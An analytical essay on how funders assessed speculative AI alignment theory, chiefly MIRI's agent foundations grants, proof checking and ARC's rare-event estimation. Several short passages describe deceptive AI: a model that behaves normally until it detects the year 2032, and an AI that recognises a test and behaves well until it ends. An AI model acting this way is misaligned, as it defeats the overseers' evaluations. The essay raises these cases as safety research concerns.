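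People also stay in jobs out of habit, loyalty or need, so a departure is usually more informative than a decision to stay. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of recruits would still be doing the research after two years if it were valuable, and 50% if it were not. Staying then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.50 = 1.4, and leaving has a ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. One of each gives 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, so the departure slightly outweighs the decision to stay. Funders shouldn't simply multiply these ratios across a whole team, because colleagues influence one another and one disagreement with a manager can cause several departures.

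A funder using this test would have judged the machine learning agenda unfavourably early on, because its researchers had moved on within two years of its launch. Agent foundations would have done better, since Garrabrant was still leading that work two years after joining and Demski was still at MIRI at the end of 2019. But Demski reported turning against the "classical decision-theory" approach, which treats learning and decision-making as separate problems, and spending more time on the theory of learning. A funder who looked only at who had stayed would have missed that an informed recruit had lost confidence in part of the original programme.

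Many of the engineers reached the two-year mark around 2020, when MIRI's leaders gave up on the project that had most excited them. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to different experiments. MIRI did not say how many did each, or how many of those who left had lost faith in the research rather than no longer having a suitable job. The check would have come too late to warn a funder, because the leaders announced their own verdict at about the same time. Staff are among the few people who can judge research that outsiders can't read, and confidential interviews with them in 2019 might have revealed any doubts sooner.

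In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing.

In August Demski was working without a salary and had not yet secured any funding, but had opened an account for small donations and expected to keep working mainly on when an agent can trust its successors. A network set up to support several of the former staff received only small amounts of money, according to a comment on MIRI's newsletter by someone involved, and the staff were mostly applying for grants separately.

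Continuing without pay is much stronger evidence of belief in the research than accepting a good salary to start it, but it is not conclusive. Demski had spent about seven years at MIRI, and people there and elsewhere had advised against switching to something else. That may have been good advice for a specialist even if a newcomer should have chosen another subject. Soares and Yudkowsky also knew the research from the inside, but had stopped supporting it because they thought time was running out. The best-informed people therefore disagreed about whether the work could still matter, and a funder could not have settled that by counting how many stayed.

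## What can be checked directly

Funders look at recruits, advocates and reputations because they can't easily check the research itself. By 2026 some of the research had become easier to check. A funder could have a computer check a proof, and some theorists were testing their ideas on neural networks.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a form that a computer can check. It treats a proof as an object of a particular type. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns the same two proofs in the opposite order. A small core program called the kernel checks that every step has the right type, however the author found the proof. An AI system can write a proof by trial and error, and the kernel will reject it if there is a gap. Someone who trusts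 the kernel and its axioms has to read only the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

Lean would have shown whether the proof of Lemma 7 in *Asymptotic Convergence* was complete. It would have rejected the step that applied an inequality about a fixed number to a random one, because Lean gives these different types. It also prints a warning wherever an author leaves out a proof, as MIRI did for the claim about a Markov chain. But an incomplete proof doesn't make a theorem false, and Lean could not have shown that this one would be easy to fix.

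A proof checker replaces an external reviewer only in checking whether the arguments are sound. It would not have flagged the missing references in *Asymptotic Convergence*, or that the theorem put almost no limit on how long learning could take.

### Alignment theory that computers have checked

MIRI's paper on reflection used the proof checker HOL4, and researchers have since formalised other results relevant to alignment. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves in Lean a 2023 result by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras about debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. In the original theory of debate, a judge with limited time could answer very hard questions correctly, but the debaters needed unlimited computing power. The 2023 protocol lets an honest debater win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent that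 uses far more.

In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called this "a fairly simple theorem" and the original paper "just a baby step". The theorem represents human judgement as an oracle, an imaginary device that gives each possible answer to a question with some fixed probability. Lean can confirm that the protocol works with such an oracle, but only experiments with people could show whether human judges are similar enough to it for the protocol to work with them.

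People can easily claim too much for a checked proof. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and describes it as "a rigorous foundation for AI alignment". The theorem states that anyone whose choices between gambles obey a few axioms acts as if maximising the average value of some measure of utility. It dates from the 1940s, and mathematicians already knew it was true. The Lean proof doesn't help answer the open questions, which are whether an AI system's choices obey the axioms and whether its utility measure matches what people want.

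Much alignment theory also lacks the formal definitions it would need. *lunatic at large's shortform* reported that game theory was almost completely absent from Lean's main mathematical library, and urged people who want AI models to prove results about alignment to start by formalising the questions.

### AI-written proofs and the value of an impressive theorem

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version for Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The conjecture, which specialists had worked on for years, implies that for many optimisation problems it is generally infeasible to improve even slightly on the standard approximate solutions.

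When only very able mathematicians could prove hard theorems, a hard theorem was strong evidence of its authors' ability. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 30% of exceptional groups and 3% of other groups would once have produced an impressive theorem within a few years. Exceptional groups were then 10 times as likely to produce one, so a theorem would raise the chance that a group was exceptional from 20% to 71%. If AI systems raise these figures to 60% and 30%, exceptional groups are only twice as likely to produce one, and the same theorem raises the chance from 20% to only 33%.

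The change does not affect older work. MIRI's researchers proved their theorem about logical induction in 2016, when no AI system could have done it for them. The change also does not make a new theorem less useful, since a true result about debate is equally useful whether a person or an AI system proved it.

The number of papers a group writes has also become a less reliable sign of progress. On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv described the cap as a stopgap response to AI and complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". One person could still post 24 papers a year, which gives a good chance that at least one would impress a reviewer by luck.

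The choice of definitions still needs human judgement. Suppose a paper defines a system as safe if it never takes an action on its own list of forbidden actions. A system with an empty list is then safe, and Lean will accept a proof of this. An AI system of 2026 might well prove that the other properties of logical induction follow from the rule that no fast trader can exploit the market, but somebody first had to suspect that this was a good rule for a reasoner to satisfy.

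AI systems may learn to do this too. Aaronson's post quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture invents a completely new construction. The conjecture was already precise, so people could check whether the construction worked, but nobody has a similar test for a definition of safety.

In 2026 a new nonprofit, Resolution, began trying to automate much of alignment theory. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that theory has "more sources of ground truth" than experimental work that tries to improve scores on a test, which is true of proofs. In its launch post, Resolution also argued that a principled approach gives better filters for choosing what to work on, but this is a claim about relevance, which a proof checker such as Lean can't verify.

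### Testing theory on neural networks

Dewey wrote in 2017 that he had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone fix the system or design a better one. He thought attempts to use a description this way would be very informative, and were the most likely thing to make him more confident in HRAD. If HRAD was going to apply to advanced systems, he expected some early results to apply to the systems that existed then.

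The most developed attempt to connect alignment theory with neural networks comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016, has worked on the theory. The center's researchers want to estimate how often a network will do something catastrophic, including things too rare to show up in testing, whereas HRAD tries to describe an ideal reasoner. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

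Hilton's team tried several methods on small language models with one to four layers. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity did better than plain random sampling but worse than importance sampling, which tests more of the inputs likely to cause the rare behaviour and then corrects for having favoured them. So the best method still relied on running the model and finding examples.

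Alignment Research Center's *ARC progress update* (2025) describes how the centre then reorganised its research around a more concrete goal, which was to estimate a network's behaviour more efficiently than random sampling can. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows why knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose a network gives a dangerous output only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of about one in a million. All three hold together with a probability of

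10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Seeing this happen once would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately and multiply the results, using about three million samples in all.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reached the goal for one simple kind of network, the multilayer perceptron. Each layer takes a list of n numbers, where n is the network's width, computes n weighted sums of them, and applies a simple function to each sum, such as turning negative numbers into zero. Wu and colleagues chose the weights at random and tried to calculate the network's average output over random inputs.

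The calculation is easy for a single number. If the number follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every negative value is replaced with zero, the average is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average with a typical error of 1% would take about 21,000 random samples.

For a whole network, the algorithm passes a summary of the numbers' distribution from layer to layer without running any input through them. The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order cumulants describe how pairs of numbers vary together, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm calculates exactly how a weighted sum changes the cumulants, but has to approximate the effect of the function that follows. Tracking more orders of cumulants makes it more accurate but takes more computation.

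One run of the network takes about n² operations, and sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to get a typical error of ε. For a fixed number of layers, the costs therefore grow like this:

sampling: n² ÷ ε²
best algorithm: n ÷ ε²

Wu and colleagues proved this n-fold advantage for wide networks and small target errors, assuming that the function in each layer is a polynomial. They also ran experiments with the more usual function that sets negative numbers to zero. In networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, their algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, sometimes reaching the same accuracy with less than a hundredth as many operations.

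The algorithms did even better on rare events. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with the computation needed for N samples, the algorithm could sometimes estimate a probability 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. For a million samples, that would be a probability of one in 100 million. However, the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because the team had not adapted them to the hardware.

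A concrete goal like this also lets outsiders show their ability without relying on a reviewer's opinion. In *Predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry describes the centre's contest on this problem, which offers more than $150,000 in prizes. One entrant who improved on the published algorithm wrote that language models had done almost all the work.

The main limitation is that the networks were random and untrained. Training can make some of the higher-order cumulants important, and the present method can't identify which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center hopes to supply this information as "advice" and update it at each step of training, but considers this much harder than what it has done so far. It has also trained a small network to imitate another by using the method's estimates instead of samples, though the results were no better than with ordinary training.

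An Alignment Research Center researcher admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the team does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it as advice, and adds that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". MIRI's theory in 2016 had no comparable test that it could visibly fail.

These results would not have satisfied Dewey. They show that theory can produce useful predictions about a neural network, but the network has no abilities and MIRI was developing a different kind of theory. They are therefore better evidence for the centre's approach than for HRAD.

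### Whether success would carry over to more capable systems

A method that works on present AI systems may fail on more capable ones. In an interview with Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, predicted a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) warns that many safety techniques rely on the AI being unable to outsmart people. For example, a test of behaviour becomes useless if the AI recognises it and behaves well until it is over.

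A calculation from a network's weights doesn't rely on untested behaviour resembling tested behaviour. But the network could be too complicated to analyse. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody could learn more from its code than from running it. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to watch structure form during training, before anything could hide it.

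Results on small networks can also show how a method's performance changes with size. The advantage of Wu and colleagues' algorithms over sampling grows with width, which is encouraging, but the algorithms get worse with depth. For a network with L layers of width n, they conjecture that the squared error when tracking K orders of cumulants is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ. In the experiment with four layers and a width of 256, L/n is 1/64, so each extra order would cut this limit by a factor of about 64, ignoring constants. With 64 layers of the same width, each extra order would cut it by a factor of only about four.

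Failure on an easy case is usually more informative than success. Suppose a method that would work on very advanced AI has a 90% chance of working on small trained networks, and a method that would not work on advanced AI has a 40% chance. If a funder initially gives the method a 10% chance of working on advanced AI, success on small networks raises that estimate to 20%, while failure lowers it to about 2%. This reasoning applies only if the method was supposed to work on small networks, so a funder should ask for a prediction about existing systems before paying for the test.

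### How funders assessed theory in 2025 and 2026

In its 2025 request for proposals, Open Philanthropy set aside about $40 million for 21 areas of technical research. Applicants began with a 300-word summary. The areas it most wanted to fund included estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a model's internal activity, as the Alignment Research Center was trying to do. It warned that it would set a high bar for conceptual work and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

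Open Philanthropy required projects to study large language models or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them. It also asked theorists to check that real neural networks did not commonly violate their claims. It preferred that work on the nature of agency include experiments, because earlier work had been "divorced from real-world AI systems". A proposal like MIRI's from 2016 would have had trouble meeting these conditions. Open Philanthropy still used applicants' records where tests were hardest to run. For new approaches to superintelligence, it wanted people who had already made progress in a difficult field with little feedback.

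The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened a competition called the Alignment Project in July 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria:

- **Relevance:** the project must fit the fund's aims and address a well-defined problem.
- **Feasibility:** the plan must be realistic for the time and money available.
- **Innovation:** the work must do more than make small improvements to existing research.
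- **Actionability:** it must have tangible outputs and a way for others to use them.
- **Capacity:** the team must have the expertise and record to do the work.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that applications had to pass all five criteria, so a strong team could not make up for an irrelevant problem. AISI had no preference between theory and experiments, and it accepted research papers as outputs. But it recommended projects of four to six months, which is very short for open-ended theory.

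UK AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. An AISI researcher helped each shortlisted team improve its proposal, and a separate panel assessed the improved version so that nobody judged a proposal they had helped to write. One funded project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, applies the theory of incentives to controlling AI systems.

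Both funders still used several of the five proxies:

| Proxy | Alignment Project | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation and record | Asked for the team's five most relevant outputs | Funds teams it believes in generously |
| Expert opinion | Used expert reviewers and a moderation board | Consulted technical advisers on which areas to fund |
| Notable results | Could count as part of the team's record | Could count as part of an applicant's record |
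| Uptake | Asked how others would use the findings | No general requirement |
| Recruiting | Asked whether the team could deliver | Made part of Resolution's grant depend on hiring |

Coefficient Giving has since put more weight on who the researchers are. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it approved $10 million for an institute that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to get top mathematicians working on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after their first conversation. A Fields Medal is excellent evidence of mathematical ability but not good evidence that someone will choose the right problems in AI safety, and AI systems are making mathematical ability less scarce. Tsimerman's standing may be more useful for attracting other mathematicians.

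The largest of these grants is the $160 million for Resolution. It is 320 times as large as MIRI's 2016 grant, and Coefficient Giving took six weeks to confirm it. Resolution will receive a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing power. Meeting those conditions would show that Resolution can use the money, but not that its theory is any good. Coefficient Giving defends its speed by arguing that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to grow. If so, a slow investigation could do more harm than a few bad grants. But six weeks leaves little time for detailed reviews like those of 2016, even though AI systems could now check the proofs.

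In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat would continue agent foundations research at Resolution in the spirit of their old team at MIRI, and would try using AI to speed it up. Gillen doubts that the research will be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, which is what Coefficient Giving is hurrying to prepare for.

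## Combining the signals and comparing them with what happened later

After gathering the available signals, a funder still has to decide how much to give. Open Philanthropy made this decision for MIRI four times between 2016 and 2020, and its published explanations got shorter as its yearly support grew.

### How Open Philanthropy arrived at $500,000

In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought it could defend giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. With $1.5 million a year, MIRI would have stopped prioritizing fundraising and hired core staff as fast as it could. The choice was mainly about how much MIRI should grow, since it could survive without the grant. It was spending about $2 million a year, had at least $2.4 million in reserve, and expected other donors to cover most or all of its costs.

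Open Philanthropy listed many reasons for giving something, and most of them had little to do with the quality of the research:

| Reason for giving | Does it concern the quality of the research? |
|---|---|
| The unfavourable assessment might be wrong, and other funders were unlikely to pay for such work | Yes |
| The research might improve, especially under the new machine learning agenda | Yes |
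| A grant might bring more people, and a wider range of approaches, into AI safety | Partly |
| MIRI had described the alignment problem early and in detail | No |
| MIRI had helped other researchers and organisations get started | No |
| MIRI shared Open Philanthropy's values | No |
| MIRI could put the money to use at once | No |
| MIRI's senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more | No |

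Only two of the reasons for the grant concern the research: the funder might have misjudged it, and MIRI might do better later. Neither is evidence that the research was good, so the grant was not an endorsement of agent foundations.

Open Philanthropy also had reservations that went beyond the research. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid of being associated with it. If so, a larger MIRI might have put some people off alignment, however good its theorems were.

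Open Philanthropy chose the amount it felt would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It expected to give similar amounts to strong academics in the field, though not the very strongest. It did not consider MIRI's research alone as valuable as theirs, but thought MIRI's other good effects made up much of the difference.

When a funder chooses a grant's size partly for how people will read it, the size is hard to interpret without an explanation. A funder that admired the research but worried about MIRI's manner might also have given $500,000, so Open Philanthropy's long public explanation was a necessary part of the signal.

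### Dewey's 10%

In 2017 Daniel Dewey tentatively gave HRAD a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI systems. He put the chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20% if they did little other alignment research, and about 10% once he accounted for such research. He thought the 10% figure was the right one for making decisions.

Dewey did not show how he got from 20% to 10%, but one can partly reconstruct it. He was about 75% confident that other research was more promising than HRAD, mainly research on training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If HRAD added nothing in all of those cases, its chance of helping would be:

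0.20 × 0.25 = 5%

His higher figure implies that HRAD would still help in some of them. He mentioned, for example, that a theory of logical uncertainty might be needed to make the other approach reliable. The two questions are also connected. If AI developers do need a theory of ideal reasoning, it is probably because learning from people has worked less well than Dewey hoped. HRAD would then add more than a simple multiplication suggests.

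The 10% was the chance that a mature theory would help, and nobody had one. If MIRI had a one in five chance of completing such a theory, its work had only a 2% chance of helping.

A small chance can still justify a grant if success would be valuable enough. Suppose a grant of $500,000 raises the chance of a mature theory by one percentage point. Using Dewey's 10%, the chance that the grant makes the difference is:

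0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1%

The grant is then worth making if the funder would pay $500 million for certain success. Somebody who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone would pay far more. If the credence is 1% instead of 10%, the required value rises to $5 billion, but the same person would probably pay that too. This kind of calculation supports nearly any research that might reduce the risk from AI, so a funder also has to compare the research with other uses of the money.

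In making this comparison, Dewey considered HRAD's neglect by others, its weakness at bringing experts into the field, and how easily each kind of research could use more money. MIRI could use more immediately, whereas other technical safety grants usually also took a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time. He used his 10% estimate to argue for keeping the programme at about its existing size, but was ambivalent about paying for it to expand. In the same year, after the very positive review of logical induction, Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $1.25 million a year.

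### What happens when one sign repeats another

Dewey's estimate drew on the advisers' opinions, the lack of advocates and his trust in MIRI's researchers. Anyone who combines signals like these has to consider how much they overlap.

Suppose a programme has a 10% chance of being valuable, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert praises it and another funder supports it. Each of these signs appears for 60% of valuable programmes and 20% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the two are independent, the odds become:

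(1 ÷ 9) × 3 × 3 = 9 ÷ 9

That is a 50% chance. If the other funder simply followed the expert, its support adds nothing, and the odds are:

(1 ÷ 9) × 3 = 3 ÷ 9

That is a 25% chance. A funder who overlooked the connection would think the programme twice as likely to be valuable as it should.

Partial copying weakens the evidence nearly as much as full copying. If the other funder follows the expert half the time and judges independently the other half, then after the expert's praise it would support 80% of valuable programmes and 60% of the rest. The second ratio falls from 3 to 1.33, and the chance that the programme is valuable is 31%, compared with 25% under full copying and 50% under full independence.

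The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives money from donors in the effective altruism community to speculative projects, shows how such overlaps arise. Its *April 2019* (2019) grant report lists $50,000 for MIRI and $30,000 each for three independent researchers whose work MIRI's researchers would assess. A MIRI researcher had recommended one of the three, and the fund manager who recommended all three had co-founded a company with another. Oliver Habryka, a second manager, recommended $30,000 for the doctoral student Alex Turner, though he doubted that Turner's line of research would achieve much. Habryka relied on other researchers' praise and would not have recommended such a large grant without it.

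These were sensible people to ask, since few others could judge the work. But an outsider might count the fund's support for MIRI, MIRI's good opinion of a researcher, and the fund's support for that researcher as three independent signs, when all three could come from the same small group of people who trust one another.

A grant can also mislead other donors. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) warns that individual donors sometimes seem to think the funder's investigations have gone deeper than they have. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which left room for other donors. Their support was independent evidence only to the extent that Open Philanthropy's grant had not prompted it.

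### The committee that sized the 2019 and 2020 grants

By 2019 Open Philanthropy found it hard to decide how much to give its largest grantees in the effective altruism community, and felt it did not understand each of them well enough to oversee them properly. It therefore had a committee of staff and trusted outside advisers recommend the sums, instead of a single programme officer.

The members read materials that the organisations submitted, then met to discuss them and how much more money each organisation could use. Each member then voted on how to divide a set budget among the grantees, with the option of saving part of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set the final amounts.

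| Grant to MIRI | Amount | Period | How Open Philanthropy set the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff judgement, partly about what the figure would signal |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Average of the committee's votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Average of the committee's votes |

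An average gives an enthusiast more influence than a majority vote would. If four members want to give a group $500,000 and the fifth wants to give it $5 million, the average is $1.4 million, though a majority would have chosen $500,000. Open Philanthropy wanted to leave room for individual judgement because its "hits-based" approach accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes, and a future success may have only one early supporter.

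Averaging the members' votes reduces the effect of one member's quirks but does not correct a mistake that all the members share. If every member thinks well of a group because of the same early warnings about AI, the average will reflect that reputation as strongly as any single vote. Open Philanthropy described the committee as "a small set of close-in people", so its members may well have shared many sources.

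Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* says that the funder saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups, and that the committee's pooled judgement set the grant amount. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant, so its most recent detailed reasons were still those of 2017, when it remained sceptical of MIRI's research.

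The new grant and the last payment from 2019 together came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budgets for 2020 and 2021, according to MIRI (2020). Open Philanthropy's yearly funding was nearly nine times its 2016 rate, while MIRI's budget was about 3.7 times its 2016 size, so Open Philanthropy's share of the budget had risen from about a quarter.

The increase could have happened without anyone coming to think better of the research. The committee was dividing a fixed sum, so MIRI's grant also depended on the size of that sum and on how the other grantees looked. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants had also paid for some of MIRI's growth. If a funder covers a steady share of a grantee's budget, each grant that helps the grantee grow leads to a larger one, even if nobody has learned anything new about the work.

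### The evidence that MIRI's privacy removed

In November 2018, three months before the first of the committee's grants, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone specifically decided to release them.

MIRI kept work private partly because it thought its half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders, and partly because it wanted to spend its time doing research rather than explaining and defending it. Its researchers had also found that they thought more freely when they knew their meetings would stay private.

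MIRI also worried about helping people build dangerous AI. It compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Publishing interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that tracks the largest possible rounding error, would make computers more reliable but no faster. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat, but it helped researchers invent the machine learning systems that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own discoveries would resemble, so it preferred to wait.

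The policy left funders without two of the five proxies when judging the research MIRI considered most important. Without published results, a funder had no theorem to judge, and other researchers had nothing to use or extend. The funder also couldn't commission the kind of outside review that found the faults in Lemma 7. For instance, Nate Soares reported having solved the original version of a problem from MIRI's first agenda, about how an agent can trust its successors. He said that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", but until then readers couldn't check the result.

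MIRI recognised that donors would find it harder to tell whether its work was worth supporting. It said it could now accept such drawbacks partly because money was less of a constraint than before. Open Philanthropy's large grant the previous year had probably eased that constraint, and so made it easier for MIRI to stop supplying the evidence a funder would want.

MIRI still published some work. In 2020 its leaders were most interested in two new frameworks. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without fixing in advance where the agent ends and the world begins. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner is considering. Kosoy's draft on optimal predictors had received very mixed reviews in 2016, and a later version appeared in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. But MIRI warned that its public work was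 "unrepresentative of our research as a whole", so a funder could have learned little from a favourable review of these papers about where most of its money was going.

A funder can get around this by having an independent specialist read the private work in confidence. Open Philanthropy did not say whether anyone on its committee had done so.

### MIRI's own verdicts

When MIRI announced its private research in 2018, it wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some of its staff hoped the work might lead to ways of tackling all the basic problems of alignment. In December 2020, eight months after MIRI announced its largest grant, Soares said the project had largely failed.

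Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. If the execution was poor, a funder would have reason to support another team working on the same idea, but a flawed theory would be a reason to stop supporting the idea. If the subject was very hard, the grants may have been reasonable bets. Soares had seen all of the work and still could not tell which explanation was right, so a funder who had seen little of it had almost no chance of doing so.

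The failed project was an attempt to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand than gradient descent, the method deep learning systems use to adjust themselves during training. MIRI began it after the 2016 review, so the reviewers had not assessed it, and its failure was not a failure of HRAD.

The 2017 review that helped increase MIRI's funding was about logical induction, but much of MIRI's effort then went into a different project. MIRI thought the two were closely related, but the new work depended on engineers building software, and a theorem is only weak evidence that the people who proved it can do that. All four of Open Philanthropy's grants were for general support, so MIRI was free to move the money to the new project, for which the review provided little evidence.

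MIRI's decision to part with its agent foundations team in 2024 was about HRAD work. MIRI first considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, and it praised some of the team's work as "stellar". MIRI had turned to persuading policymakers and the public that frontier AI development should be shut down.

MIRI said it ended the research because of the speed of AI progress, and it did not report finding a flaw in the theory. A funder in 2016 could have been right about the quality of the research even though it later ended.

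### How the rise of deep learning bears on the 2016 verdict

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning has produced systems that can prove theorems specialists had worked on for years, so that scenario now looks much more likely.

A change of this kind can lower the value of a theory even if nobody learns anything new about its mathematics. Suppose, to use invented figures, that HRAD has a 5% chance of helping if deep learning gets there within the 20 years and a 25% chance if it does not. A funder who gives the deep learning case a 30% probability should put HRAD's overall chance of helping at:

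0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 19%

If the probability of the deep learning case rises to 90%, the overall chance falls to 7%.

The advisers' opinion therefore looks better than it did, but two things limit the credit they should get. They agreed about what would follow if deep learning succeeded, but Open Philanthropy's account does not include a shared forecast that it would. Also, although few people have found a use for HRAD in deep learning systems, nobody has yet shown that it is useless for them.

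In 2018, many of MIRI's staff thought advanced AI might arrive soon, and some were alarmed by recent progress. They worked on an alternative to deep learning because they expected a very advanced system built on the principles of that time to be too opaque to align, not because they expected deep learning to fail. If they were right, the success of deep learning is bad news for everyone and does not show that MIRI chose the wrong problem. But it does make it less likely that anyone will build advanced AI on the foundations MIRI was looking for.

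Developers have since used methods closer to Dewey's preferred alternative than to HRAD. AI companies now routinely train their models on human demonstrations and feedback. No one yet knows whether this training will keep systems aligned when they are much more capable than people, so the comparison with HRAD is not yet settled.

### A retrospective check on speculative grants

MIRI is a single case, and a funder would learn more from the results of many similar grants. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) checked the outcomes of 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made in two funding rounds at least two years earlier. Many of the grants went to individuals, and the 23 covered a wide range of projects besides alignment theory.

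| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%. The table shows a somewhat higher rate, since 11 of the 23 grants (48%), with about 40% of the money, did at least as well as expected. The rate depends heavily on what one assumes about the six grants with little information. It is 65% (11 of 17) if they are left out and 74% (17 of 23) if all six succeeded.

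Sempere at first took a lack of public information about a grant as a sign that it had failed. When he followed up on some of these grants, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. An outsider who took MIRI's silence after 2018 as proof that it was doing nothing would have made the same mistake. MIRI's own account in 2020 showed that silence is not evidence of success either.

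The ratings were quick judgements from brief online searches, and Sempere left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) later estimated that the earlier review contained two significant mistakes and about six minor ones. The ratings also measure success against expectations, not reductions in risk. One success was a grant of $39,000 for Robert Miles's videos on AI alignment, whose average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere noted that the important question was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change. That was still uncertain, so even the retrospective evaluation had to use audience size as a proxy.

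Sempere's review of organisations shows how sensitive numerical estimates can be to their inputs. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, used a model that gave about 95% confidence that extra money would do more good there than in AI safety. With Sempere's own inputs, the model gave about 50%. Sempere had hoped to produce estimates that donors could use to rank organisations, but did not manage to. He left out most of the groups, including MIRI, that a yearly guide for donors already covered.

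### Judging each proxy by what followed

Suppose a funder estimates that a grant has a 10% chance of success, and a critic thinks the chance is only 1%. If the grant fails, that hardly helps to decide between them, because failure was 90% likely on the funder's estimate and 99% likely on the critic's. A set of 30 independent grants would be a much better test. The chance that all of them failed would be only about 4% if each had a 10% chance of success, compared with 74% if each had a 1% chance.

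With that caution, the five proxies can be compared with what happened.

Funders were right to credit MIRI's early warnings, since governments and leading AI researchers now take the risks of advanced AI seriously. MIRI was less accurate about its own research. None of its staff expected one project to end soon, but it was largely over two years later. Dewey had relied on the researchers' optimism when he set a minimum for his estimate, which is a reason to set such a minimum lower. This was only one project, though, and MIRI's leaders deserve some trust for announcing the failure themselves. Sempere found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better than others. This suggests that a record of similar work is a better guide than a record of foresight, though he looked at only a couple of dozen grants.

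The experts' judgments of relevance held up better than their judgments of technical progress. The advisers' doubts about relevance look stronger after ten years of deep learning. Their comparison of MIRI's work to that of an unsupervised graduate student looked too harsh within months, when MIRI published *Logical Induction*. But most of the reviewers had not seen that result, and they may have been right about the papers they had seen.

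The main theorem in *Logical Induction* is still impressive, so Open Philanthropy was not wrong in 2017 to think better of MIRI's technical ability. It would have been wrong only if it had taken the theorem as a sign that MIRI's other projects would succeed, or that the theory would be useful for the AI systems people were about to build.

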